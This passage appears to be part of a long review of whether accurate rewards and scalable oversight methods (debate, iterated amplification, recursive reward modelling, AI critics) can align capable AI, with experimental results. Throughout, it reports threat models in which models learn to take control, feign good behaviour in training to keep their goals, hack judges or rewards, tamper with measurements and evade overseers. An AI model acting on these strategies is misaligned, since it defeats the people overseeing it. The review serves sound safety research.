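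Something other than the reward then has to determine which strategy the model learns. A model that wants to help people, one that wants high scores and one with a strange mixture of drives could all behave identically in training but very differently after deployment, when taking control becomes possible. Cotra compares this to evolution, which selected for reproductive success but produced people who want companionship, money and prestige. She expects that penalising a failed attempt to take control would mostly teach the model to be more patient.

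Cotra set aside advanced forms of amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate, which are the methods Karnofsky has in mind, because there was no strong evidence that they could keep up with AI's abilities. She added that even if they could, there would still be risks, though different ones. Karnofsky agrees in Cold Takes' *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* that disaster is likely without specific countermeasures.

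In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that current training methods would give a superintelligence strange goals that nobody chose, and that it would kill everyone while pursuing them. More accurate scoring would not solve this, because training selects for how a model behaves, and many different goals can lead to the same behaviour.

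The researcher Steven Byrnes has made a similar argument about debate. Rewarding a model for winning debates makes it value something about winning, but leaves it neither for nor against taking over the world. If the model plans well enough, it may see that power would bring more of whatever it values, for example by letting it hack the judge. Byrnes thought the simplest form of debate training was more than 50% likely to produce destructive motives. He acknowledged that a model might instead want to win within the spirit of the rules, and that extra measures aimed at its motives might lower the risk.

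Researchers have long treated the accuracy of the reward and the model's goals as separate problems. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) asked of amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate whether people would like a model that really pursued the training objective (outer alignment), and whether training would produce such a model (inner alignment). He paired each method with an additional technique to address inner alignment, such as tools for inspecting the model's internal workings.

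Hubinger now worries most about training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business. At the start of 2024 he gave this a 20–25% chance of being a catastrophic problem. He reasons that such tasks reward gaining resources and influence, and that enough of this training will create an agent with long-term goals of its own. The agent then has a reason to behave well during training so that its goals aren't changed, and even a perfect reward won't correct them because it finds no bad behaviour to penalise. He thinks companies have done little training of this kind so far but are moving towards it. He has become less worried that a model could become misaligned just from learning to predict text, and now puts the chance of catastrophe from that at 1–5%, down from 5–10%.

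The optimists' main reply is that training may favour honesty even when dishonesty would earn the same reward. Garriga-Alonso argues that models already understand human values fairly well from learning on human writing, and Karnofsky hopes that a small amount of accurate reinforcement will be enough to build on this. Cotra thinks it would be "brittle" to rely on training having such a convenient bias. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind has also suggested that models won't learn to attempt takeover, because companies will mostly train them on tasks that take a week or a month, which is too short for takeover to be a useful strategy. Irving rejects this because a plan that takes years can consist of steps that each take less than a week.

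Time matters too. A commenter on *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's position, estimated that AI takeover would be about a third as likely if people had three years to work with near-human AI before it became superintelligent.

UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) gives a more developed reply. It argues that an accurate reward might be enough if developers continue training after deployment and the stakes are low, which in Christiano's sense means that a few decisions can do only a little damage. A model that starts to misbehave then loses reward before it can do much harm. The paper's example is an AI that does research in an offline data centre. It works for 12 hours and sends back a paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. They use the paper only if it passes several debates about whether it is sound. Three debates that each wrongly passed 10%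 of flawed papers would together pass only 0.1% if their errors were independent, but still 10% if they all made the same errors.

The reply matters to Karnofsky and Leike's case because this system is close to the human-level researcher they hope for. But the reply assumes that the model isn't far beyond human ability. It also needs evidence that the model isn't avoiding high-scoring strategies during training to stop them from being reinforced. Nobody knows how to get that evidence reliably, and UK AISI's team doesn't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument along these lines.

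Recent experience in industry also gives the critics some support. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says that using AI judges to reward a model for following written principles can be very effective in the average case but can also be brittle. The results depend on which situations the training covers and how well the model generalises to others. In an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that were outside their task and against the spirit of their training. Irving recalls a similar failure from around 2022, when DeepMind's Sparrow model avoided racist answers to factual questions but readily wrote racist poems.

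Better grading of the situations already in training might not have prevented either failure. Pachocki describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but he believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

### Where the two sides disagree

More effort could still make a large difference. Greenblatt has written that the risk is "very elastic to how much people try", and that international coordination and significant investment in safety could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7%. Irving expects that the methods that work may be slower and more expensive than the ones that don't, and suggests that a temporary pause would give companies room to use methods that are 2 to 10 times slower. Whether moderate investment would be enough depends on the answers to these questions:

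- When people split a hard task into parts that they can check, does the evaluation of the whole stay accurate?
- Do AI critics help a weaker evaluator notice flaws it would otherwise miss, and do they still help as the gap between the evaluator and the model grows?
- Does debate favour the truth, both in theory and before real judges, and does it still do so when models train to win?
- Can developers base part of the reward on a model's internal states without teaching the model to disguise them?
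- If the reward is accurate, will the model learn the goal that its developers intended?
- How much do the methods cost, and will AI companies pay for them?

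## Whether splitting a task into parts keeps the evaluation accurate

The best-known version of task decomposition is iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*.

One of their examples is choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. A person's overall impression may be far from the best judgement, and it would take ten years to see how a system turned out. But the person could ask several copies of an AI model to compare the designs' usefulness, compare their costs and look for risks. Each copy could divide its question further, for example by splitting cost into construction, maintenance and disruption. The person would then weigh the answers, which involves value judgements as well as facts.

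### How iterated amplification works

Training repeats a cycle:

1. A person takes a question, puts a series of sub-questions to the current model, and writes an answer after seeing the replies. Christiano and colleagues call the person and the copies, working together, the amplified system.
2. A second model learns to imitate what the person did, which was to choose the sub-questions and combine the replies. It can then take the person's place for most questions, so the person doesn't have to answer thousands of them.
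3. The main model learns to give the amplified system's final answer directly, without splitting the question.
4. The amplified system now has a better model to consult, so it can answer harder questions, and the cycle starts again.

At first the model's replies are useless, and it learns only to answer questions that the person can answer alone. It then helps the person answer slightly harder questions, learns to answer those alone, and so on. The split doesn't have to be efficient, because even if ten copies working together do only 10% better than one copy, their answers are still worth learning from. Christiano and colleagues trained the model to copy these answers, but they expected many real applications to use the amplified system's judgements as a reward instead.

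If the imitation were perfect and the cycle went on forever, the model would answer as a person would if they could consult a copy of themselves, who could consult another copy, and so on. Christiano calls this idealised process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Hubinger points out that the safety of this form of amplification depends on whether such a tree of people would give safe answers, and its usefulness on whether the tree could solve hard problems.

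The factored cognition hypothesis is that hard thinking can be split into short, independent pieces. The tree can solve hard problems only if this is true. In *Solving math problems by relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe a piece as self-contained if someone can solve it without knowing about the wider task. For instance, a person working on one piece of a physics problem wouldn't need to know that it involved physics.

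### How errors add up

Suppose an evaluation depends on 64 sub-answers, each 99% reliable, and a single error spoils the result. If the errors are independent, the evaluation is correct with probability 0.99⁶⁴, or about 53%. If a check finds and corrects nine in ten errors, each sub-answer becomes 99.9% reliable and the probability rises to about 94%. Splitting a task is attractive because small parts should be easier to check this well.

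The calculation leaves out the work of combining the answers. If people combine the 64 answers in groups of four, they need 16 combinations, then 4, then 1. If each of these 21 extra steps is also 99% reliable and nobody checks the work, the final answer is right only about 43% of the time.

A bigger problem is that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their errors are not independent, as the calculation assumes. In the extreme case, a single shared misunderstanding causes all the errors, and the 64 answers are either all right or all wrong. The combined answer is then right 99% of the time, but a check by another copy may catch nothing in the remaining 1%. If training taught the model to make only errors that the check misses, the check would be useless, and the accuracy calculated for independent errors would fall from 94% back to 53%.

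Checkers can also reject sound work. A checker who wrongly flags 1% of sound steps would reject about 47% of 64-step pieces of work in which every step is sound.

Some tasks are less fragile than this. A report can still be useful with one weak paragraph, and people can sometimes notice an error because two sub-answers contradict each other. Only experiments can show how quickly reliability falls in practice.

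### Experiments from 2018 to 2024

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. A hand-written program stood in for the person. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples with correct answers. Amplification learned almost as fast without those answers, and it called the program only 6,000 to 24,000 times, depending on the problem. Amplification needed about twice as much computation per question.

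Errors did build up with depth. In one problem, the model had to work out where an item ends up after the same reshuffle is applied many times. The program split 32 reshuffles into two lots of 16, so the model had to get both halves right. If it is 99% accurate on each half, the combined answer is about 98% accurate, and the model loses a little more accuracy when it learns to imitate that answer. These losses were small enough for the method to work. But the program split each problem in a way known to be correct, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments did not test whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

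Experiments with people were less encouraging. In late 2018, Goldhaber and Evans had 103 volunteer programmers work in relay on mathematical programming problems. Each volunteer had ten minutes before handing over their notes and code to someone who hadn't seen the problem. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The volunteers spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four.

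This was not a rigorous comparison. The players were inexperienced, and 15 of the problems had chains of no more than five people. But one failure is relevant to evaluation. After the longest chain, of 41 people, the code still contained a one-line bug that had probably stopped them from solving the problem. A participant recalled making the most progress when there was a clear, separate job to do, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. But finding a bug often meant understanding both the problem and the code, and some players needed the whole ten minutes to read what others had written.

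Ought (2020), a research organisation that studied factored cognition, then tested whether people could evaluate an argument one step at a time. An expert read a film review and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert supported the claim with sub-claims and short quotations, and another expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to be valid, and the argument passed only if every step passed.

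The experiment covered 49 arguments and 2,722 judgements. When Ought set the pass mark to keep false acceptances low, the judges accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. Overall accuracy was 69%, compared with 65% when judges saw the claim with quotations but no sub-claims, and 55% when they saw the claim alone. Accepting only 1 in 25 false claims would be a good result for a reward signal, even though the judges also rejected 14 of the true ones.

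However, Ought chose the pass mark after seeing the data, and the result depended heavily on that choice. The judges disagreed so much that the best setting amounted to using the most sceptical opinion on each step. Under another plausible setting, nine of the false claims passed. Ought couldn't tell whether adding sub-claims had helped.

Its analysis of the mistakes is more informative than the percentages. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which fits teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature adults. The clues to this were scattered through the review, so no short quotation could capture them. Similarly, a reviewer can make it obvious that a film is good without stating it in any one sentence.

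### Summarising books and repairing programs

OpenAI tried decomposition on a much larger scale in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). A version of GPT-3 summarised short passages of each book, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had summarised the whole book. People compared alternative summaries at each level, and their choices trained a reward model. They judged each summary only against the text it was based on, which at the higher levels was other summaries, so they never had to read the book. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting the same kind of data without splitting the task would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

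For the final test, people read 40 popular new books in full and rated summaries of them out of seven. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six, and over 15% scored five. Summaries written by people sometimes received these scores too, but on average the model's summaries scored much lower than people's.

Its scores for whole books were also well below its scores for any of the separate steps. Errors had accumulated as summaries were combined, as the arithmetic above would predict. Some errors came from missing context. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand for a dance, but the model saw only that passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. A judge who sees only the same passage might well approve the mistake. Other errors came from omitting details that were too minor for a chapter summary. A growing love or resentment can be a major theme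 of a novel without being the main point of any chapter. The reward for each step can therefore be accurate for what the judge was asked to assess, even if the final summary misses what matters in the book.

More training at the upper levels didn't fix this. Models trained only on the opening part of each book did about as well as models trained on the full tree, and the last full-tree model was worse than the one before it. Splitting the task did make mistakes easier to trace, because a reader could follow a suspicious statement down through the summaries to the original passage.

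All of these experiments used a fixed way of splitting the task or left the splitting to people. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had a model learn which splits help. They took incorrect programs that GPT-4 had written for difficult programming contests. GPT-4 then rewrote each program as a set of smaller functions that gave the same outputs, and programmers tried to repair it. To teach GPT-4 which splits were helpful, Wen and colleagues measured how quickly people repaired programs divided in different ways, and showed GPT-4 five pairs of examples.

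In a test on 30 problems, non-experts fully repaired 30% of the original programs and 63% of those divided into parts, slightly more than the 57% that experts repaired without the division. Experts repaired 90% with it. Dividing the programs also cut the time non-experts needed to reach the same partial score from 40 minutes to 12. The gains were largest on the hardest problems, where evaluators most need help.

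Splitting the task also helped AI judges. On one set of problems, it raised GPT-3.5's accuracy at telling whether GPT-4's programs were correct from 6% to 22%, but a judge with 22% accuracy is still far too inaccurate to supply a reward.

People did no better than chance at guessing which of two splits would be more helpful, while GPT-4 chose correctly 78% of the time after seeing five well-chosen pairs of examples. This is encouraging for moderate investment, because so few examples were enough to improve on human intuition. The main gap is that GPT-4's mistakes in the tested programs were unintentional. Wen and colleagues didn't test programs with subtle errors that people tend to overlook, and training a model against this sort of evaluation would reward it for producing them.

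### Rewarding each step

Process supervision rewards the steps of a model's work as well as, or instead of, its final result. Suppose a model's calculation contains two mistakes that cancel out. A judge who sees only the answer rewards the whole calculation, including the mistakes, but a judge who checks each line can reject them. A fuzzy task may have no natural steps, but developers can still split its evaluation into rubric criteria.

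Recent work has mostly used such rewards to make agents more capable. Under GRPO a long run of actions usually gets a single score, which doesn't show which actions deserved it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, Terzolo, Sinha and Sacha (2026) divide the reward by sub-task before updating the model. They tested this on four benchmarks, one of which uses a rubric to grade long research reports. Their method also cut the time per training step by about 11% on a benchmark of simulated science experiments.

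Step rewards create new opportunities for reward hacking. A model that earns reward for each sub-task it declares might declare pointless ones. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) looked for this in a model that invents practice tasks for an agent, but found that with rewards for sub-tasks, the model took fewer actions on average, and more of them contributed to the finished task. But splitting isn't always useful. In *SubSearch* (2026), a small model trained with rewards for its intermediate search queries did worse on a set of questions that didn't necessarily need splitting.

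It is also hard to know whether a split is good. *DecomposeRL* (2026) notes that earlier systems for checking factual claims either prompted a model to write sub-questions or trained it to copy reference examples. The training did not measure whether the sub-questions helped the checker. *SCRIBE* (2026) found that when researchers reworded a model's instructions, it still divided solutions into similar sub-goals and gave them similar scores. That rules out one source of random error, but a judge can still be consistently wrong.

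*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) comes closest to amplification. A single model splits up a task, hands the parts to copies of itself, and grades their work against rubrics that it also writes. The model could cheat by adjusting a rubric to suit whatever the copy produced, so the method fixes each rubric before the copy starts work. To discourage the model from writing easy rubrics from the outset, the method also rewards it when its rubrics rank attempts in the same order as verified results, which come from an automatic score for the whole task. The method can spread a reliable reward over many sub-tasks, but it doesn't supply one for fuzzy tasks that have no such score.

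Long-term forecasts have the opposite difficulty, because a reliable score exists but arrives too late. If a model optimizes only for near-term rewards and a judge scores its forecast of next year's events today, it has an incentive to make the forecast look impressive rather than accurate. Redwood Research's Arun, in *Recursive forecasting* (2026), suggests a chain of short forecasts instead. For a November election, the model predicts in August what it will answer in September; in September, what it will answer in October; and in October, who will win. Developers reward each prediction for how well it matches the next one, and the last for how well it matches the election result.

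In theory, the model's best strategy at every stage is to aim for the true result. If it expected a mistake in its September forecast, it should also expect to notice and avoid that mistake when September came. A consistent bias could still build up. If each forecast were two points more optimistic than the forecast or result it was predicting, the October forecast would be two points too high and the August forecast would be six points too high. Arun expects training to correct this, since every biased step produces a visible error.

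The proposal requires that developers keep control of the reward until the event happens and that the model believe they will give it as promised. The forecast also shouldn't influence the result. Arun warns against training another model to score well on these forecasts, because that model could learn to tamper with the measurements later used to check them. This rules out the most direct use of the proposal here, rewarding a research plan according to its forecast results.

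### Judgements that don't split

Many real tasks are more like novels than shortest-path problems. Ten engineers can often design a better product than any one of them could, but they do it by constantly explaining things to each other until each understands much of the whole. They need this shared understanding because, for example, a problem with a laser may be easiest to solve by changing the software. A hundred people who each worked a tenth as long, and saw only their own piece, would probably fail. Hubinger similarly points out that if some problems need sudden insight, and a tree of people can't reproduce it, amplification won't be competitive on those problems.

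Christiano and colleagues partly answer this by saying that the split is only used to produce training data, and that the finished model can learn to treat a problem as a whole. But the model can't learn an insight from the amplified system if that system never produces it. Copies of a model are also easier to organise than employees, because they have no careers to protect and can work one after another for as long as necessary. However, conflicting interests can't be the only reason that organisations struggle, because well-meaning people in small companies have trouble coordinating too.

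A stronger reply is that only the evaluation has to be split. A model can design the product in whatever way works best, as long as people can divide the job of checking it. Recursive reward modelling relies on this. Flashes of insight would then be much less of a problem, since people can often verify an idea they wouldn't have had. But this reply doesn't help with Ought's film reviews or the relay's one-line bug, where the checking itself needed context that nobody had.

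### Parts that mislead only in combination

Sub-answers that are each acceptable can also mislead when combined. Suppose one function in a program checks that a user may open a file, and another function opens it a moment later. A code reviewer could approve each function, but an attacker could still swap the file between the check and the opening. One of Ought's arguments, that a film reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world, failed in a similar way. The sub-claims established that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see the film spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges missed this problem, and the opposing expert had no quotation that could expose it.

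To catch flaws that arise only when parts interact, the person can also ask about combinations of parts. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) splits the defence of a computer network into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how those attacks might interact. This works well with two parts, but 64 parts form 2,016 pairs and 41,664 groups of three, so the person has to guess which combinations matter. Debate may shorten the search, because an opponent with a reason to find the flaw picks one branch of the tree of subtasks for the judge to examine.

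Persuasive errors may also spread more easily than ordinary ones. If people near the top of a large tree receive conflicting answers, they will pass on the ones that convince them, which may not be the right ones. Hubinger hopes that careful control over what the people in the tree do would prevent this. Ought's judges tended to believe even false claims, which suggests that preventing it would take some effort.

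How developers assign the reward affects whether a model has any reason to mislead people in this way. Wu and colleagues rewarded each summary separately, so the model got no extra reward if a misleading chapter summary later raised the score of the whole-book summary. This removes one incentive to plant errors that work together, but it also means the model loses no reward when a chapter summary leaves out a detail that the rest of the book depends on.

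## Whether AI critics help a weaker evaluator

Splitting up an evaluation helps only if someone can do each part well. Recursive reward modelling gives some of the parts to AI assistants trained on people's judgements. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed it for tasks whose results people can't assess alone, for example because the results are too technical or their effects take too long to appear.

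### How recursive reward modelling works

The method repeats a cycle:

1. People judge a simple assistant's work without help. A reward model learns from their judgements, and the assistant trains against the reward model.
2. The assistant helps people judge a more capable system. It might summarise a long document, look for errors or examine the system's internal workings.
3. A new reward model learns from these assisted judgements and supplies the reward for the more capable system.
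4. The systems trained so far help people judge the next one.

Suppose a developer wants an AI to write fantasy novels. Having people read every draft would make the reward far too expensive. AI assistants could instead summarise the plot, follow how the characters develop and check the grammar. Most educated people could do these tasks themselves, so they can also tell whether an assistant has done them well.

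The assistants' tasks must be easier than the task they help to judge. If people found a critic's work as hard to assess as the work it criticised, they would need another equally good critic before they could train this one. The recursion has to end at a task people can judge without help.

Leike has given a simple example. One agent proposes a plan, and another names the plan's greatest weakness. A person decides whether the weakness is real and how serious it is, then judges the plan accordingly. Write φ(x, y) for "the person passes plan x after hearing objection y". The planner succeeds if

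∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

which means that there is a plan x that the person would pass whatever objection y the critic raised. Each further level of assistants adds another "there is" or "for every". In theory, a person who can only check φ could therefore help to train systems for much harder problems. The analogy is loose, because training doesn't reliably find the best plan or the most damaging objection.

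Unlike the version of iterated amplification that Christiano and colleagues tested, recursive reward modelling splits up only the evaluation, so the model can produce its answer in any way that earns reward. Leike and colleagues still regard the method as a kind of amplification that learns from rewards instead of examples.

This freedom makes gaps in the evaluation more dangerous. If the assistants check the novel's plot and grammar but nobody checks whether it is original, training may produce a well-written copy of another book. Leike and colleagues suggested having one agent list the aspects to evaluate and another look for omissions. They did not determine whether one assistant's mistakes would cause larger mistakes in the next system, or whether training could reduce them.

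### What happened when people used AI critics

Two studies at OpenAI tested the first step of this process. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. They asked people to find as many flaws as they could in a summary, alone or with up to eight critiques from a model. People given critiques found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time.

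Some of those extra flaws might have been false claims that people accepted too easily. To check, the researchers had writers produce summaries with a deliberate, subtle flaw. People found it 45% of the time with the critic's help, up from 27% without it, but still missed it more than half the time. The writers considered about 70% of people's criticisms valid in both conditions.

Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault, but the models' ability to criticise their own summaries improved even faster. This is some evidence that AI critics can keep helping evaluators as models grow. However, models could sometimes classify a summary as flawed without being able to say what was wrong with it, so their critiques may not tell an evaluator about every flaw they detect. There was no clear sign that this gap shrank as models grew.

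In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train CriticGPT, a critic of computer code based on GPT-4. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and tried to choose bugs that an existing critic would miss at least one time in three. They then rated critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could more easily tell a good critique from one that only sounded good.

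CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than experienced contractors who spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred AI critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. By a rough extrapolation, ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much initial training compute to miss as few inserted bugs as CriticGPT. This is some of the best evidence for moderate investment, since training a critic cost far less than building a much larger model.

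CriticGPT also helped outside programming. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training examples that a contractor had rated "flawless". When people re-reviewed answers in which it had reported a problem, they substantially lowered the rating 24% of the time, compared with 6% when a second person reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem.

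But CriticGPT invented bugs much more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also included more invented ones. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and varying how strongly they favoured longer ones when selecting among them, but they didn't know which balance would produce the best training data. People working with CriticGPT found about as many bugs as it found alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so they helped mainly by filtering out false claims.

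McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether a model trained on the assisted judgements would write better code, because doing so would have been too expensive. They warned that critics might remove some human biases but introduce consistent new ones, which could make the reward worse.

More recent human studies are less encouraging. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who knew that an AI model was right most of the time but not always. In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions about law, medicine and an invented language called Lojban. The model's answers were right 75% of the time. After talking to the model, people were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting its answers. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which helped when the model was wrong but didn't significantly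 improve their overall accuracy.

In the second study, 106 freelancers each checked GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Half of them also received a list of points that GPT-4 suggested looking up. Freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. Ten people who did the research without seeing any AI output were right 73% of the time. After their research, the freelancers were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when they were wrong. They may have treated each detail they confirmed as evidence for the whole answer.

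A weaker evaluator can have high accuracy and still contribute little. If the model is right 75% of the time, someone who always accepts its answer will also be right 75% of the time, but will accept every wrong answer as well as every right one. Rad and colleagues' measure J is then zero, and the model can't learn anything from the reward.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed Samuel Bowman and colleagues' 2022 sandwiching experiment, in which people working with an AI model did better than either did alone. On factual questions, participants who talked to the model for more than one turn did worse than those who didn't. People working with the model may have done well mainly by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. This strategy becomes less useful as models come to know nearly everything their evaluators know.

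The studies used old models and simple kinds of help. Experts thought only about 40% of GPT-4's suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. A well-trained critic might therefore still succeed, but the results do show that assistance needs to be tested against just trusting the model.

### How developers train critics now

CriticGPT learned from people's ratings of its critiques. Another option is to reward a critic when its advice leads to a better answer. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) had one model answer a question, a critic comment on the answer, and the first model revise it. They found that rewarding the critic only for the result of the revision produced poor critics.

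One version gave the critic a reward of 1 if a wrong answer became right, 0.2 if a right answer stayed right, and 0 if the final answer was wrong. Suppose an answer is 70% likely to be right, and asking for changes has a 30% chance of making a wrong answer right and a 50% chance of making a right answer wrong. Leaving the answer alone gives the critic an average reward of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. Asking for changes gives 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.16, even though it reduces the chance of a right final answer from 70% to 44%. In the experiments, this reward made critics too aggressive. Rewards based only on the final answer, or on whether it had improved, made them too cautious.

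Xi and colleagues fixed this by training the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic earns reward only for saying correctly whether the original answer is right. In the second, it also earns reward for successful revisions. The method improved a model with 7 billion parameters by about 9% on the kinds of task used in training and about 6% on others. To help a judge, a critic must be able to tell right answers from wrong ones, and it generally has to do this better than the judge can. But both stages need problems with known answers, so the method can help with fuzzy tasks only if the critic's skill carries over to them.

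A critic may be able to help a model more capable than itself. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a critic with 1.7 billion parameters commented on the work of a model with 8 billion. On 60 competition mathematics problems, the critic alone solved 40%. The larger model solved 71.7% alone and 75% after revising its answers using the critic's comments, a gain of two problems. The gain was larger on an instruction-following test, where a different pair of models went from 61.6% to 72.1%.

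The comparison lacks an important alternative in which the larger model revises its answer without a critique. On the instruction test, 77.8% of the problems had at least one right answer in 16 attempts without revision, compared with 90.8% after revision using the weak critic's comments. The figure was still 88.0% when the researchers chose, wherever they could find one, a critique that had turned a right answer into a wrong one. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from making a second attempt.

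Jin and colleagues then trained the larger model to answer as it would after a useful critique, but without seeing one. This improved its performance over successive rounds. They decided which critiques were useful by checking whether the revised answer was correct, so they still needed an accurate source of reward in addition to the weak critic.

### Checking the critic's reasons

Invented flaws become a bigger problem as models improve. Suppose a critic detects 80% of serious flaws but also invents flaws in 20% of sound answers. If half of 1,000 answers are flawed, it gives 400 true alarms and 100 false ones. If the model improves and only 50 are flawed, it gives 40 true alarms and 190 false ones. The critic's error rates haven't changed, but a person who trusts it will mostly penalise good work.

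A reward for correct verdicts does little to stop this, because a critic can reach the right verdict for bad reasons. The problem is especially serious when a critic only has to choose the better of two responses, since a guess is right half of the time. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, address it with a "MetaCritic", which lists the key points that a good critique should make and checks whether the critic made them. If the critic gets m points right, omits u and misstates e, its critique scores

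2m / (2m + u + 2e)

If there are five key points, a critic that gets three right and omits the other two scores 0.75. If it misstates one of those two instead of omitting it, it scores 0.67, so a false statement lowers the score more than an omission. The critic gets credit for this score only if its verdict is also right.

The MetaCritic learns from 12,000 comparisons for which people wrote critiques. Training then extends it to 48,000 comparisons for which only the preferred response is known. The resulting reward models outperformed the alternatives on seven benchmarks. This is a promising way to get more use out of expensive human critiques, and it applies to tasks without clear right answers, such as creative writing. But the score covers only the listed points, so a critic can invent a flaw unrelated to them without lowering the score.

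Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) faced the same problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* when they trained a model to write mathematical proofs. Their verifier read a proof, listed its flaws and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. At first the verifier's reward depended on how close its score was to a human expert's, so it could get full reward by giving a bad proof the right low score while describing errors that weren't there.

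A second checker, the meta-verifier, learned from experts' ratings of the verifier's reports to judge whether the reported problems existed and justified the score. The new reward multiplied the verifier's accuracy by the meta-verifier's rating, so reporting a nonexistent error could reduce the reward for a correct score to zero. The meta-verifier's average rating of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in scoring proofs. Because the meta-verifier's ratings were also part of the reward, some of the rise may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier rates highly rather than writing better reports.

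The proof-writing model also had to assess its own proofs, and this self-assessment counted for 24% of its reward. A fatally flawed proof could earn 0.24 if the self-assessment identified the flaw, but it earned nothing if the self-assessment rated the proof as perfect and the verifier noticed the flaw. A sound proof with an accurate self-assessment earned 1.

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find. The researchers then had the verifier examine each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier check any problems it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reports that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed no problems, the proof received full marks. These automatic labels entirely replaced human ones in the last two rounds of training. In the researchers' quality checks, the labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

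With extensive searching and checking, the finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded the final proofs, so these results don't depend on the verifier's grading.

This is close to what Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018. People trained a checker for an easier task. That checker helped train another for a harder task, which then rewarded the model doing the work. The method requires that reviewing a reported error be easier than finding one from scratch, and Shao and colleagues found that it was. Mathematics is a favourable case, though, because experts can usually agree on whether a step follows. A dispute over a weakness in a research plan may be much harder to settle.

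### When the critic and the model make the same mistakes

As with split-up tasks, repeated checks add little when they all miss the same errors.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. Raw agreement is misleading because accurate models agree often anyway. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If the observed figure is 91%, they have half of the possible extra agreement:

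(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

Their own measure builds on this idea, but also uses the probability each model assigned to each answer and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

They then had nine AI judges assess answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers accounted for the models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers to be right, and 67% of a large Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

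Training against such a judge would reward the mistakes that the two models share. Using a critic from another developer should help, but Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. They tested models from early 2025 or before, so the problem may have grown or shrunk since.

Recchia and colleagues cite a 2025 study that gives another reason, besides shared blind spots, to doubt that models can check what they can produce. Language models in the study often couldn't refute subtly wrong programs, even for problems they could solve themselves. This is direct evidence against Leike's claim that evaluation is generally easier than generation, at least for finding hidden errors.

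### Chains of supervisors

Recursive reward modelling needs many steps to reach very capable systems, and a mistake at any of them could spoil the rest. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how likely such a chain is to succeed. They treat each step as a contest between an overseer, called the Guard, and a more capable AI trying to evade it, called the Houdini. Each gets an Elo rating, as in chess, and the Guard wins with probability

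p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

where E_H and E_G are the two ratings. Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a Guard rated 400 points lower has about a 9% chance. These ratings measure skill at the particular contest. In the model, they rise in a straight line with general ability, except where an AI is too weak to play at all or where extra ability no longer helps.

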